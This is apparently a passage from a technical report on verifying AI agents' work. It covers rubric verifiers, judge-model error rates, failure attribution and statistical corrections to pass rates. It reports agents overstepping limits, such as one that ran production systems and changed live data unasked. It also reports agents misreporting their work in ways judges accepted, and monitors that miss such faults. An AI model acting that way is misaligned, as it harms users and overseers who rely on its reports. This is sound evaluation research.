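The score is 9/10, or 0.9. If the third criterion counted, the score would be 9/14, or 0.64, because the agent would lose points for failing to buy something that wasn't for sale. Rosset and colleagues treat 0.8 or more as a pass in their experiments, so excluding that criterion turns a fail into a pass. If the agent had also signed up for the delivery plan, the side-effect pass might add a criterion worth two points, and the agent would earn neither. The score would then be 9/12, or 0.75, which is a fail.

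### Invented criteria and errors counted twice

Rosset and colleagues attribute roughly half of their verifier's improvement during development to better rubrics. The model often invented requirements in early rubrics. In one task, a user asked an agent to find a concert on Eventbrite and then songs by the performers on Spotify. An early rubric also required ticket prices and links to both websites, so the agent scored 5 out of 9 and failed. Without the three invented criteria, the same work scored 5 out of 6 and passed.

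Another fault was penalising one mistake several times. In one task, an agent had to find which member of two boy bands had the longest surname and report that person's net worth. It chose Timberlake instead of Kirkpatrick, then correctly looked up Timberlake's net worth. The improved verifier deducts points for the wrong choice but not for the lookup, because the lookup was reasonable given what the agent believed. The outcome is still marked as a fail because the user got the wrong person's net worth.

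Early versions also wrote the rubric and scored the run in a single model call. The model tended to write criteria that matched what the agent had done, so the rubric now comes first.

A rubric can also require something impossible. People carried out all 175 candidate phone tasks for *iOSWorld* (Jang, Woodside and colleagues, 2026) by hand and had to correct 44. Some described flights that didn't exist, and some had criteria that no agent could meet in the app.

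If a company has runs with known results, it can learn a rubric from them. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (2026) describes a system that learns one from runs a program has already checked. The rubric can then replace the program where running it again would be too expensive or unsafe.

How a company combines the criteria also matters. In *iPrefBench*, Claude Opus 5 met 91.6% of the criteria for carrying out the requested actions, such as making a restaurant booking, but it met every criterion, including those for the right restaurant, time and party size, in only 47.7% of tasks. An average score is useful for comparing agents, but it doesn't show how often an agent makes an error that leaves the result useless to the customer, such as booking the wrong evening.

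### How well the Universal Verifier agrees with people

Rosset and colleagues tested the verifier on two sets of runs by a small web agent, Fara-7B. Their own experts labelled 140 runs, and outside annotators labelled another 106. The researchers compared the verifier with two earlier ones, WebVoyager's and WebJudge, running on their usual models.

| Verifier | False acceptance rate (140 / 106 runs) | False rejection rate | Kappa |
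|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager | 45% / 60% | 24% / 12% | 0.31 / 0.13 |
| WebJudge | 22% / 40% | 33% / 12% | 0.44 / 0.26 |
| Universal Verifier | 1% / 8% | 32% / 31% | 0.64 / 0.58 |

The Universal Verifier rarely accepts a failed run, but it rejects almost a third of the successful ones. If 70 of 100 runs are successful, then at the rates from the second set it would pass about 48 successful runs and 2 failed ones. It would reject the other 50, including 22 successful ones. That suits a company that can recheck half of the work but must avoid letting mistakes through.

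The results on the second set are less impressive than they look, because they use labels that the annotators gave after reading the verifier's verdict. Against the annotators' earlier labels, kappa was only 0.39, and the verifier rejected 62% of the runs that people had considered successful. The annotators changed about one in six of their outcome judgments after seeing the verdict, and 33 of the 34 changes were to agree with the verifier.

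Some of these changes were clearly corrections. In one run, the agent had set all the right filters for a used Porsche but picked a car that wasn't the cheapest, and an annotator noticed the mistake only after reading the verifier's explanation. Other annotators may have deferred to the verifier. Rosset and colleagues conclude that the verifier agrees with people about as well as people agree with each other, but that holds only for the labels given after the annotators saw its verdicts. Before that, the annotators agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.57.

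The human expert who designed the verifier needed three weeks and 32 experiments to reach a kappa of about 0.7 on the first set. Rosset and colleagues then gave Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6 as an automated researcher, the design principles and the code but not the prompts. The kappa of its verifier levelled off at around 0.55 after about a day. Rosset and colleagues describe this as 70% of the expert's quality in 5% of the time, although the ratio of the two kappas is closer to 80%.

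The automated researcher mostly made small edits in response to individual mistakes, whereas the expert drew general rules from them, such as separating minor quibbles from critical failures. The automated researcher found further improvements when it started from the expert's finished version. But repeated runs with identical prompts gave kappas from 0.64 to 0.71, so some of those gains may be luck. The expert's peak of 0.7 may also be partly luck, since the three-run average in the table is 0.64.

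### How much the stronger model explains

The Universal Verifier used GPT-5.2, a much stronger model than the two older verifiers used. Rosset and colleagues therefore tested the older verifiers with GPT-5.2 and, in a separate experiment, tested the Universal Verifier with older models. The table combines the results of both experiments, which used the set of 140 runs.

| Verifier | Model | False acceptance rate | False rejection rate | Kappa |
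|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager | GPT-4o | 45% | 24% | 0.31 |
| WebVoyager | GPT-5.2 | 10% | 44% | 0.43 |
| WebJudge | o4-mini | 22% | 33% | 0.44 |
| WebJudge | GPT-5.2 | 7% | 57% | 0.33 |
| Universal Verifier | GPT-4o | 36% | 12% | 0.53 |
| Universal Verifier | o4-mini | 15% | 25% | 0.59 |
| Universal Verifier | GPT-5.2 | 1% | 32% | 0.64 |

Rosset and colleagues attribute the gains to the verifier's design rather than the model, which is mostly right for kappa. Kappa rises by 0.33 from WebVoyager with GPT-4o to the Universal Verifier with GPT-5.2, and about two thirds of that rise comes from the design.

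On this set, false acceptances fall by 44 percentage points, from 45% to 1%, and the stronger model accounts for 35 of those points. The split is the same whether one changes the model or the design first. With GPT-4o, the Universal Verifier still accepted more than a third of failed runs. The design mattered more on the 106 runs that outsiders labelled, where WebVoyager with GPT-5.2 still accepted 28% of failed runs, compared with the Universal Verifier's 8%.

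The three verifiers also receive different information. WebVoyager's verifier doesn't get the full list of actions, and WebJudge doesn't get the agent's final answer, while the Universal Verifier gets both. Some of the apparent benefit of rubrics may therefore come from a more complete record.

### Simpler judges of web and phone agents

An earlier benchmark, *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025), tested 12 such judges on 1,302 runs by web agents that experts had labelled. No judge had a precision above 70%, so at least 30% of the runs that each one passed were failures. The rule-based checks from the benchmarks that the runs came from had a precision of 83.8% but recognised only 55.9% of the successful runs. One rule failed an agent for answering a question about national parks with a full sentence instead of just "Acadia National Park".

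The judges often accepted what the agent wrote. One agent had to open the product in the second row and second column of a page. It opened one in the first row and wrote that this was the right product, and the judge accepted the claim. Another put cereal in the shopping cart without buying it, and the judge described the cereal as purchased.

Precision was low partly because only 27% of the runs succeeded. The best judge, which used GPT-4o, had a precision of 69.8% and passed 83.1% of the successful runs, which implies that it also passed about 13% of the failed ones. If 53% of the runs had succeeded and the judge's error rates had stayed the same, its precision would have been about 87%.

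In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) collected 931 labelled runs of phone agents across 59 apps and used them to test six judging methods with five models. Accuracy ranged from 76% to 91%. The most accurate method was a simple judge that received the task, the list of actions and 48 screenshots taken at even intervals. It scored 90.9% with Gemini 3 Flash and 90.8% with GPT-5-mini, and none of the more elaborate methods was significantly better with any model. WebJudge scored 3.1 points lower and used 20 times as many tokens.

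This seems to contradict the Universal Verifier's results, but neither study compared the Universal Verifier with this simple judge. A company could start with the simple judge and add a rubric only if that reduces errors on its own labelled runs.

The choice of model also affects which errors a judge makes. Wang, Gu and colleagues looked at runs that at least four of the five more elaborate methods got wrong. With GPT-5-mini, 30 of the 48 errors were false rejections, often because the judge relied on the last screenshot and missed that the agent had finished earlier. With the older open model Qwen2.5-VL-72B, 71 of 78 were false acceptances, mostly of runs that ignored a condition such as "nearest" or left the task unfinished.

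### Records too long to read at once

Text logs are usually short enough for a model to read in full. In one dataset, τ-bench retail runs average about 4,900 tokens. Screenshots take up far more room, and a run on a desktop computer can include hundreds of them.

Showing the judge only the last screenshot takes the least compute, but in the phone study this gave an accuracy of 83.8% with GPT-5-mini, seven points lower than with 48 screenshots. More screenshots don't always help if they have to be smaller. When the total number of pixels stayed the same, 12 larger or 48 smaller screenshots worked about equally well, but accuracy fell to 86.7% with 192 tiny ones.

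Sampling screenshots at even intervals can miss something that appears only briefly, such as a notice that the agent has joined a delivery plan. The Universal Verifier avoids this by rating every screenshot before it selects any. This takes many model calls, 65 for a run with 47 screenshots and three criteria, although most can run at the same time.

Judging each screenshot separately is a poor substitute for judging the whole run. When Jang and colleagues tried it in *iOSWorld*, the judge became more lenient but no better at telling good runs from bad ones. They kept a judge that reads the whole run, which agreed with people on 89% of 128 runs (kappa 0.77).

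Some models can now take in the full record of a run in one request. In *OSWorld-Pro*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) first asked a model about each step and each part of the task separately, which required a huge number of calls. They then went through the steps in order and told the model what it had concluded so far, but this was slow. Finally, they put the whole run into one request of up to 500 megabytes, a size that only OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models accepted. The published totals work out at about 82 cents per run for the strongest version, Sol, and 5 cents for the smallest, Luna.

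### Faults that judges miss when the work gets done

*OSWorld-Pro* also shows what a judge can miss even when it has the whole record. The benchmark divides 305 desktop tasks into 2,814 subgoals, such as "add a chart to the spreadsheet". People labelled every step of one run per task, producing 67,264 labels. For each step, they recorded which subgoal the agent was working on, whether that subgoal was feasible, and whether the step advanced or completed it. The table compares GPT-5.6 Sol's scores with those of a second person who labelled the same steps independently. Each score is the average F1 across the possible answers, so a judge can't do well by always giving the more common one.

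| Question about each step | Second person | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Which subgoal is the agent working on? | 98.4 | 97.0 |
| Is the subgoal feasible? | 91.6 | 61.9 |
| Did the step make progress? | 94.1 | 74.7 |
| Did the step complete the subgoal? | 97.6 | 94.3 |

The model is nearly as good as a person at recognising finished work, but much worse at recognising wasted or hopeless steps. It labelled only 5.1% of the steps as aimed at something infeasible, while people labelled 15.3% that way. More reasoning made this worse, since the same model labelled 9.7% as infeasible when it didn't reason. Some of the gap reflects ambiguity, such as when an option that seems missing may be in a menu that nobody has opened yet. People also agreed less on these questions.

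These weaknesses matter most when the result is right, because people then have no other reason to look at the steps. In one run, Claude Opus 5 completed every subgoal, so a check of completed subgoals would give it full marks, but at one point it spent 59 steps on actions that had nothing to do with the task.

Side effects are also easy to miss. In *AgentRewardBench*, a judge based on GPT-4o mini that saw the final screenshot found only 32% of the runs with possible side effects, and only 7% of its warnings were right. Newer verifiers do better but still have trouble judging an agent's steps. On runs labelled by outsiders, the Universal Verifier accepted 8% of those with a failed outcome but 20% of those in which people judged the agent's work poor.

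None of these studies reports how often judges miss faults in runs with a correct result. The most direct evidence is from mathematics, where verifiers in the *PRIME* study were less accurate when they had to assess the derivation as well as the answer. For the toner order, asking the judge separately whether the agent agreed to any recurring payment would be safer than asking whether the run went well.

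### Finding the first decisive error

When a run fails, the company needs to know which step to fix. Barke, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRx*, define the critical failure as the first error from which the agent never recovers. They labelled this error by hand in 170 failed runs, taking 20 to 24 minutes per run.

AgentRx writes checks based on the tools' specifications, the company's policy (if there is one) and what has happened in the run so far. Each check states when it applies and what must then be true. In one retail run, the agent looked up a product and told the customer that 11 T-shirt options were available. AgentRx generated a check that counted the available options in the tool's result, and the count didn't match the agent's. Code runs the checks that involve exact values, and a model handles the rest. A judge then reads the run, usually with the list of violations, and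 picks the critical step. It can disregard a violation that doesn't explain the failure.

The table shows how often GPT-5 picked exactly the right step, by itself and with AgentRx.

| Type of run | Median steps | Judge alone | With AgentRx |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud incidents | 3 | 80.2% | 82.5% |
| Mixed tasks from earlier datasets | 10 | 51.9% | 61.5% |
| Web and file tasks | 33 | 32.6% | 36.4% |
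| Retail customer service | 36 | 29.9% | 42.7% |

Barke and colleagues report an average improvement of 75% over an earlier method, but the gain over the same model working alone is 2 to 13 percentage points. Even that slightly overstates the gain, because the last column shows the best of several versions for each type of run. For the cloud incidents, the best version used only a checklist of questions about types of failure, not the list of violations. A cheaper version of AgentRx, which writes all its checks at once, costs 18 cents per run, compared with 5 cents for the judge alone.

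These accuracies are far below those for judging success, partly because a verdict on success has only two possible answers, while a 36-step run has 36 candidates for the critical step. Most long runs also contain several errors. Barke and colleagues found 295 in the 44 web and file runs, almost seven per run. The agent recovered from some of them, so the judge has to identify the error from which the agent never recovered.

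The visible damage also tends to come later than its cause. In one run, an agent had not downloaded a PDF but planned its next steps as if it had. AgentRx attributed the failure to a safety filter, which did block the agent at step 51, but the run had gone wrong much earlier.

*Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) found that switching to a stronger model, GPT-5.1, did not consistently improve accuracy. Many of the model's wrong answers pointed to a later step in the same chain of events, such as the one where the agent submitted its answer. Some runs had several plausible starting points, so an answer that differs from the label isn't always wrong.

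A company can still start reading at the suggested step, but should also look at the steps before it. If the supplier rejects the toner order at step 30, the cause may be a printer model that the agent misread at step 4. If the company can restore a test copy of the system, it can correct the suspected step and let the agent continue from there several times. If those runs succeed, that step is probably the one to fix.

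## Measuring the verifier's error rates and correcting reported scores

A company with a verifier will usually want to report what share of an agent's work is correct. The easiest figure to report is the pass rate, which is the share of outputs that the verifier accepts. This rate includes incorrect outputs that the verifier accepted and leaves out correct ones that it rejected, so it can be far from the true accuracy.

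### Correcting the pass rate

Suppose an agent handles 10,000 refund requests and a judge model passes 80% of them. From labelled cases, the company estimates that the judge fails 5% of correct outputs and passes 40% of incorrect ones. The passes come from both groups:

pass rate = accuracy × (1 − false rejection rate) + (1 − accuracy) × false acceptance rate

Solving for accuracy gives:

accuracy = (pass rate − false acceptance rate) / (1 − false acceptance rate − false rejection rate)

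In this example, the corrected score is (0.80 − 0.40) / 0.55, or 72.7%. If 7,273 of 10,000 outputs are correct, the judge passes 95% of those (6,909) and 40% of the 2,727 incorrect ones (1,091). That makes 8,000 passes, which matches the observed pass rate of 80%.

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to judge models and show that the raw pass rate can be too high or too low. With the error rates above, the raw pass rate is too high when true accuracy is below 89% and too low when it is above. This judge would pass 40% of outputs if all were wrong and 95% if all were right, so a pass rate well outside that range means the estimated error rates no longer apply.

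The denominator in the formula is Youden's J, which also determines how much of a real improvement shows up in the pass rate. If a new version of the agent is 10 points more accurate, this judge's pass rate rises by only 5.5 points. For this reason, Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, recommend choosing judges by J, or by balanced accuracy, which ranks them identically. In one of their examples, 83 of 1,000 outputs broke a rule. Judge A found 63 of the violations and raised 133 false alarms, while judge B found 47 and raised 69. B had the higher accuracy, at 90% to 85%, but A had the higher J, at 0.61 to 0.49, and would show more of any difference between two agents. (A company whose staff have to open every flag might still prefer B.)

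Dividing by J also magnifies errors in the inputs. A one-point error in the pass rate becomes a 1.8-point error in the corrected accuracy when J is 0.55, and a 10-point error when J is 0.1. Uncertainty in the estimated error rates is usually the larger problem. If the company's labelled cases included only 60 incorrect outputs and the judge passed 24 of them, the true false acceptance rate could plausibly be anywhere from 29% to 53%. The corrected accuracy would be 77% at the lower rate and 64% at the higher one.

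### Prediction-powered inference

The Rogan-Gladen correction uses the labelled cases only to estimate the judge's error rates. If those cases are a random sample of the outputs in the report, they also give a direct estimate of the share of outputs that are correct. Prediction-powered inference uses both kinds of information.

Suppose people label a random 200 of the 10,000 refunds and find 140 correct, or 70%. The judge passes 133 of the correct refunds and 24 of the incorrect ones, so its pass rate on the sample is 78.5%, which is 8.5 points too high. It passes 80% of the other 9,800 refunds. The simple version of the method subtracts 8.5 points from that rate and estimates an accuracy of 71.5%.

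A tuned version, called PPI++, starts from the human labels and gives the judge only as much weight as it deserves:

accuracy = human pass rate on the sample + weight × (judge's pass rate on the rest − judge's pass rate on the sample)

The weight depends on how closely the judge's verdicts follow the human labels in the sample. Here it is about 0.67, so the estimate is 70% + 0.67 × 1.5 points, or 71.0%. If the judge is useless, the weight is close to zero and the estimate depends almost entirely on the human labels.

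The table compares the methods on this sample, using the variance formulas from *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026).

| Method | Estimated accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 70.0% | ± 6.4 points |
| Rogan-Gladen | 72.7% | ± 7.9 points |
| Prediction-powered inference, simple | 71.5% | ± 5.4 points |
| Prediction-powered inference, tuned | 71.0% | ± 5.0 points |

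The Rogan-Gladen correction does worse here than ignoring the judge. Chen, Lu and colleagues prove that, with large random samples, even simple prediction-powered inference is more precise than Rogan-Gladen unless the judge is perfect.

They also tried the methods on people's choices between answers from Claude Opus 4 and three other models, using 10% of the choices as labels. The 90% intervals for Claude's win rate were 27 to 30 points wide with the tuned method and 76 to 96 points wide with Rogan-Gladen. Each comparison had only 41 to 49 labels, but by the usual formula those labels alone would give intervals 24 to 26 points wide, narrower than either method's. The judges' J was between 0.14 and 0.46, apparently too low for their verdicts to help.

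Rogan-Gladen works better when the labelled cases come from a different batch with a different share of correct outputs. Suppose an update raises the refund agent's true accuracy to 90% and the company keeps using its old 200 labels. If the judge's error rates stay the same, it will pass 89.5% of outputs. Simple prediction-powered inference will still subtract 8.5 points and give an estimate of 81%, while Rogan-Gladen will give 90%. Lee and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations. Rogan-Gladen loses this advantage if the update also changes the judge's error rates.

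### How many labels a useful estimate needs

The next table shows roughly how many labels a company needs to estimate accuracy to within 5 percentage points. It assumes that 80% of outputs are correct, the labelled outputs are a random sample, the judge's two error rates are equal, and the judge has checked a very large number of outputs. Without a judge, the company would need about 250 labels.

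| Each error rate | Youden's J | Labels with Rogan-Gladen | Labels with tuned prediction-powered inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.9 | 90 | 70 |
| 10% | 0.8 | 220 | 120 |
| 20% | 0.6 | 680 | 180 |
| 30% | 0.4 | 2,000 | 220 |
| 40% | 0.2 | 9,200 | 240 |

It is reasonable to plan for a few hundred labels, and a good judge can reduce that number by half or more. Lee and colleagues calculate that about 200 labels give an interval less than 10 points wide for a judge that passes 30% of incorrect outputs and fails 10% of correct ones. Their example assumes that the judge passes 30% of all outputs, so the corrected accuracy is zero and the interval is short partly because it can't extend below zero. If the same judge passed 70% of all outputs, their formula would require about 540 labels.

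Few judges are accurate enough for the Rogan-Gladen correction to reduce the number of human labels needed. In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) had eight models judge one another's answers to multiple-choice questions. In just 6 of the 56 pairs of judge and answering model, correcting the judge's pass rate would take fewer human labels than checking a random sample of answers directly. On a second benchmark, which included images, no pair met that standard. Even in those six pairs, the saving depends on the company being able to choose how many correct and incorrect outputs to label, which it can't do without labelling some first.

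*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) gives a rule for deciding whether to include a judge in prediction-powered inference, based on the squared correlation between the judge's scores and the human labels. If it is at least 0.4, using the judge makes each human label as informative as about one and a half labels without it. If it is below 0.2, the judge isn't worth including. In the refund example, the squared correlation is 0.38, and the 200 human labels are as informative as about 317 without the judge.

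Arawjo also recommends at least 30 labels for each system under comparison, and the accompanying software does not apply the method with fewer than 15. These are minimums for the method to work properly. With 30 labels and an accuracy of 80%, the labels alone would give an interval of about ±14 points, which is too wide for most decisions.

A company can also get a slightly more accurate estimate from the same number of labels by choosing which outputs to label. Choi and colleagues grouped GPT-5.5's answers by how confident the model was, then sampled randomly from each group in proportion to its size. With 200 labels, the typical error was 2.5 points, compared with about 2.8 for an ordinary random sample. Taking the same number from every group raised the error to 4.6 points, because most answers were in one group. Labelling only the outputs the model was unsure about would be worse still,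 since it would miss errors in the answers it was confident about.

### Error rates measured on one model may not hold for another

Labels are expensive, so a company may want to measure its judge's error rates on the current generator and reuse them for a new one. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that this can go badly wrong. It compared two small open models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, on multiple-choice questions with known answers. The judge, Mistral Large, read each model's reasoning with the final answer removed and decided whether it led to the correct answer.

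On the biology questions, the judge's J was 0.38 for Qwen but only 0.09 for Gemma. It passed around 60 to 65% of both models' incorrect answers. But it rejected 25% of Gemma's correct answers and only about 1% of Qwen's. The table shows what this did to the comparison. (The estimates are medians over many resamples, so the differences don't match exactly.)

| Method | Gemma 3 | Qwen 2.5 | Difference in points | 95% interval |
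|---|---|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 76.6% | 71.8% | +4.8 | |
| Raw pass rate | 69.9% | 82.6% | −12.7 | −17 to −8 |
| Rogan-Gladen, Qwen's error rates for both | 24.4% | 57.7% | −33.0 | −49 to −19 |
| Rogan-Gladen, separate error rates | 57.5% | 57.7% | −0.2 | −64 to +53 |
| Tuned prediction-powered inference, separate labels | 80.6% | 66.5% | +14.2 | +9 to +20 |

Gemma was the better model, but the raw pass rates put Qwen well ahead. Correcting both pass rates with Qwen's error rates widened that lead. When two models share one set of error rates, the correction divides the difference between their pass rates by J, which can enlarge the difference but can't change which model is ahead. A company that trusted the corrected scores would have confidently picked the worse model.

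Separate labels removed the false confidence, but with a J of 0.09, the Rogan-Gladen interval was too wide to be useful. Prediction-powered inference put the better model ahead but overstated its lead, and the method's interval excluded the true difference.

Some of the judge's apparent errors may have been reasonable, because the judge was told to assess whether the reasoning was accurate and sufficient, while the labels recorded only whether the final answer was right. Even so, its verdicts would be a poor measure of answer accuracy.

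Fiedler recommends measuring J separately for each model and reporting the difference between the two values with its uncertainty. For biology, the difference was −0.29, with an interval from −0.46 to −0.13, which is a clear warning against using a shared correction. However, a shared correction can be unsafe even when the interval includes zero. This happened on the mathematics questions, where the two models were almost equally accurate but the shared correction put Gemma about 9 points behind.

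The same caution applies when a company upgrades its own generator, since judges tend to accept more errors from stronger models. A company that can't label a few hundred new outputs for each version should at least label enough to check whether the old error rates still look plausible. A later section covers changes after release.

### Repeatability, agreement and validity

A judge is repeatable if it gives the same verdict when run again on the same input. It agrees with people if its verdicts match theirs, and it is valid if its verdicts depend on the quality it is supposed to measure. Companies often test one of these properties and assume the others.

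Repeatability takes the least work to test because it needs no labels. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) sensibly recommends testing it first, by checking whether harmless changes to the prompt alter the scores, and comparing the judge with people only if it passes. But a judge can repeat its mistakes, as the main judge did in Im's study of airline and retail agents. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested 21 judge models and found that highly repeatable ones often had severe position bias.

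A verifier's raw agreement with people is misleading when most outputs are correct. In Choi and colleagues' experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 classified 84% of GPT-5.5's answers correctly. But about 81% of those answers were right, so a judge that approved everything would have scored nearly as well. Correcting the pass rate Claude reported would have taken four times as many human labels as checking the answers directly. In *Reliability without Validity*, raw agreement was 33 to 41 points higher than chance-corrected agreement for every model tested.

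High agreement with human labels, even after correcting for chance, doesn't make a judge's raw scores safe for comparing systems, because the judge can agree with people on most outputs and still consistently favour one system's style. Arawjo simulated comparisons between equally good systems, in which a standard test should report a difference 5% of the time. With one biased judge whose kappa against human labels was 0.81, the test reported a difference about 37% of the time.

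In another example with constructed data, a judge scored two versions of a writing assistant on a 25-point scale. Its agreement with people was 0.83 (1 is perfect), but it favoured long answers, and the new version wrote shorter ones. The judge scored the new version 0.08 points lower than the old one. Prediction-powered inference, using 15 labels per version, estimated that the new version was 1.43 points better, close to the true gain of 1.5.

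A company can test a verifier's validity directly by editing an output and checking whether the verdict changes only when it should. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, made small substantive edits, which altered the relevant quality, and style edits, which did not. Judges that were stable under the style edits averaged 0.945 for stability but only 0.319 for responding to the substantive edits. To test the refund judge, a company could reword the apology as a style edit and remove the identity check as a substantive one.

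### What a score of 7 means

Many verifiers return a score instead of a verdict. If the score is a probability, it is calibrated when it matches the share of outputs that are correct, so that, for example, 90% of outputs scored 0.9 are correct. Suppose a judge gives 600 outputs a score of 0.9, of which 480 (80%) are correct, and gives 400 outputs a score of 0.6, of which 240 (60%) are correct. The score is 10 points too high for the first group and accurate for the second. The expected calibration error is the average gap between score and accuracy, weighted by group size, which here is 6 points.

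A low calibration error doesn't show that a judge can tell good outputs from bad ones. In this example, 72% of outputs are correct, so a judge that gave every output 0.72 would have no calibration error even though it couldn't tell them apart. The Brier score helps here. It is the average squared difference between each score and the truth (1 for correct, 0 for incorrect), so lower is better. The first judge's Brier score is 0.198, only slightly better than the 0.202 for the judge that always gives 0.72.

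Other scores use a rating scale, and judges often order outputs reasonably well but rate them too high or too low. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (Lyu and Thompson, 2026) compared 33 judge set-ups with workers who had rated AI responses to tasks from their own occupations. The workers gave 61.1% of responses at least 7 on a nine-point scale, which meant they were usable without edits. Across the judge set-ups, that share ranged from 3.0% to 97.9%, even though 25 of the 33 ordered at least 60% of pairs as the workers did.

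A judge with an accurate average score can still be wrong about individual responses and about the share that are usable. GPT-OSS-120B's average score was only 0.12 points above the workers', but it marked 17 percentage points more of the responses as usable because its scores bunched near the threshold. Lyu and Thompson removed most of the bias in the averages by adjusting the scores to fit labelled examples. The adjusted scores still explained at most 8.5% of the variation in individual ratings, partly because each response was rated by only one worker and workers disagreed, and partly because adjusting scores can't supply information that the judge didn't have.

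Apollo Research's *Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* (2026) tested 16 models on 2,904 records of coding agents' work. The researchers inserted problems, such as exposed passwords or unauthorised deletions, into real sessions, and each model rated the severity from 1 to 10. The table shows ratings for two cases. In the first, an agent asked to fix a bug and write tests also ran the full production system and made hard-to-reverse changes to live data. In the second, an agent saved a website token that was meant to be public.

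| Model | Unrequested production run | Public token saved |
|---|---|---|
| Reference rating | 8 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7 | 1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 7 | 5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 7 | 7 |

If the company sends every record rated 7 or more to a person, it will send both cases using GPT-5.5's ratings and neither using Claude Opus 4.8's. Lowering the threshold to 5 for Opus 4.8 sends only the serious case, because Opus rated it higher. No threshold can separate the two cases for GPT-5.5, which rated them the same. Over the whole set, Opus 4.8 was the best single model at ranking records by severity, while GPT-5.5's ratings were slightly closer to the reference ratings. A company looking for the 50 worst records needs a good ranking, but one that uses a fixed threshold needs accurate ratings and should choose the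 threshold separately for each model.

As in Mahmud's Verilog study, asking the same model again hardly helped, because repetition doesn't remove a consistent tendency to be harsh or lenient. Averaging scores from different companies' models worked better. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 together had an average error of 0.85 points, lower than either model alone, and adding Gemini 2.5 Pro reduced it to 0.82. Apollo Research picked these combinations using the same records it tested them on, so the gains may be smaller on new records.

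The reference ratings also came from language models, which were given a description of the problem the researchers had inserted. The researchers agreed with 99 of the 100 ratings they checked by hand, but any bias the reference models share with the judges would make the judges look better. The differences between models are therefore more trustworthy than the scores.

### What a report on a verifier should contain

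Fiedler and Arawjo both provide checklists for reporting results from judge models. The table combines their main items with others from this section, filled in for the refund judge.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Verifier | Exact model version, prompt, settings and any threshold |
| Standard and labellers | The refund criteria; two trained staff per case, with their agreement before discussion |
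| Labelled sample | 200 of 10,000 refunds, chosen at random; none used to adjust the prompt |
| False acceptances | 24 of 60 incorrect outputs: 40% (interval 29 to 53%) |
| False rejections | 7 of 140 correct outputs: 5% (interval 2 to 10%) |
| Youden's J | 0.55 (interval 0.42 to 0.68) |
| Accuracy | 71% ± 5 points, by tuned prediction-powered inference; raw pass rate 80% |
| Where the figures apply | This version of the agent, and refunds from this period |

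The report should give counts as well as percentages, because a 40% false acceptance rate could mean 2 of 5 outputs or 400 of 1,000. If the verifier gives scores, the report should also show what share of outputs was correct at each score level.

A report that compares two agents should give the verifier's error rates for each agent and the difference in J, with its interval. The company should calculate that interval from both agents' outputs on the same tasks, since some tasks are hard for both. If J is close to zero for either agent, the company should base the comparison on the human labels alone, even if there are too few to show which agent is better.

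## Using more computation to choose among candidate solutions

A company can use a verifier to improve an agent's work as well as to measure it. In best-of-N selection, the agent attempts a task N times and the verifier picks one attempt. For the billing change, a coding agent could write five versions of the fix, and the company would use the one the verifier ranks highest. The method suits code and calculations because discarded attempts do no harm. An agent that handles refunds would have to make its attempts in a test copy of the payment system, because each attempt in the real system could issue another refund.

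### Having a correct candidate and finding it

Terminal-Bench is a benchmark of tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands into a computer. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026) pooled the runs of every agent on the leaderboard for Terminal-Bench's second version and found at least one success on 88 of the 89 tasks. A verifier that always chose a successful run from this pool when there was one would therefore score 98.9%.

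A single run by GPT-5.5 scored 83.1% on average. With five runs per task, a verifier that always picked a successful run if there was one would score 92.1%. That score would be 99.99% if the runs succeeded or failed independently, but they tend to fail on the same tasks.

An imperfect verifier captures only part of this gain. Suppose an agent solves a hard task in 20% of its attempts. The verifier passes 95% of correct attempts, and the company picks at random from the attempts that pass, or from all attempts if none pass. The table shows how often the company picks a correct attempt, assuming the verifier's errors are independent.

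| Attempts | Perfect chooser | Verifier that accepts 10% of incorrect attempts | Verifier that accepts 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 5 | 67% | 56% | 61% |
| 20 | 99% | 70% | 82% |
| 100 | 100% | 70% | 83% |

With the weaker verifier, only 70% of the attempts that pass are correct, so generating more than about 20 attempts is pointless. Real verifiers can do much worse. For example, the small LeanPRM verifier described earlier was barely better than choosing at random among 16 proofs.

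### Reading the probabilities behind a score

Judge models that score in whole numbers often give two candidates the same score. On Terminal-Bench, an ordinary judge did this in 26.7% of comparisons between runs. Kwok and colleagues at Stanford, Berkeley and NVIDIA make such ties less common by using information the judge normally discards.

Before a language model writes a score, it calculates a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word). Suppose a judge rates two runs from 1 to 5. It gives run A a 60% probability of 4 and 40% of 5, and run B a 60% probability of 4 and 40% of 3. The most likely score is 4 for both, so an ordinary judge reports a tie. Weighting each score by its probability gives an average of 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 5 = 4.4 for A and 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 3 = 3.6 for B.

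LLM-as-a-Verifier calculates this average for several criteria, repeats each reading several times, and averages the results:

R = (1 / CK) × Σ<sub>c</sub> Σ<sub>k</sub> Σ<sub>g</sub> p(v<sub>g</sub>) × φ(v<sub>g</sub>)

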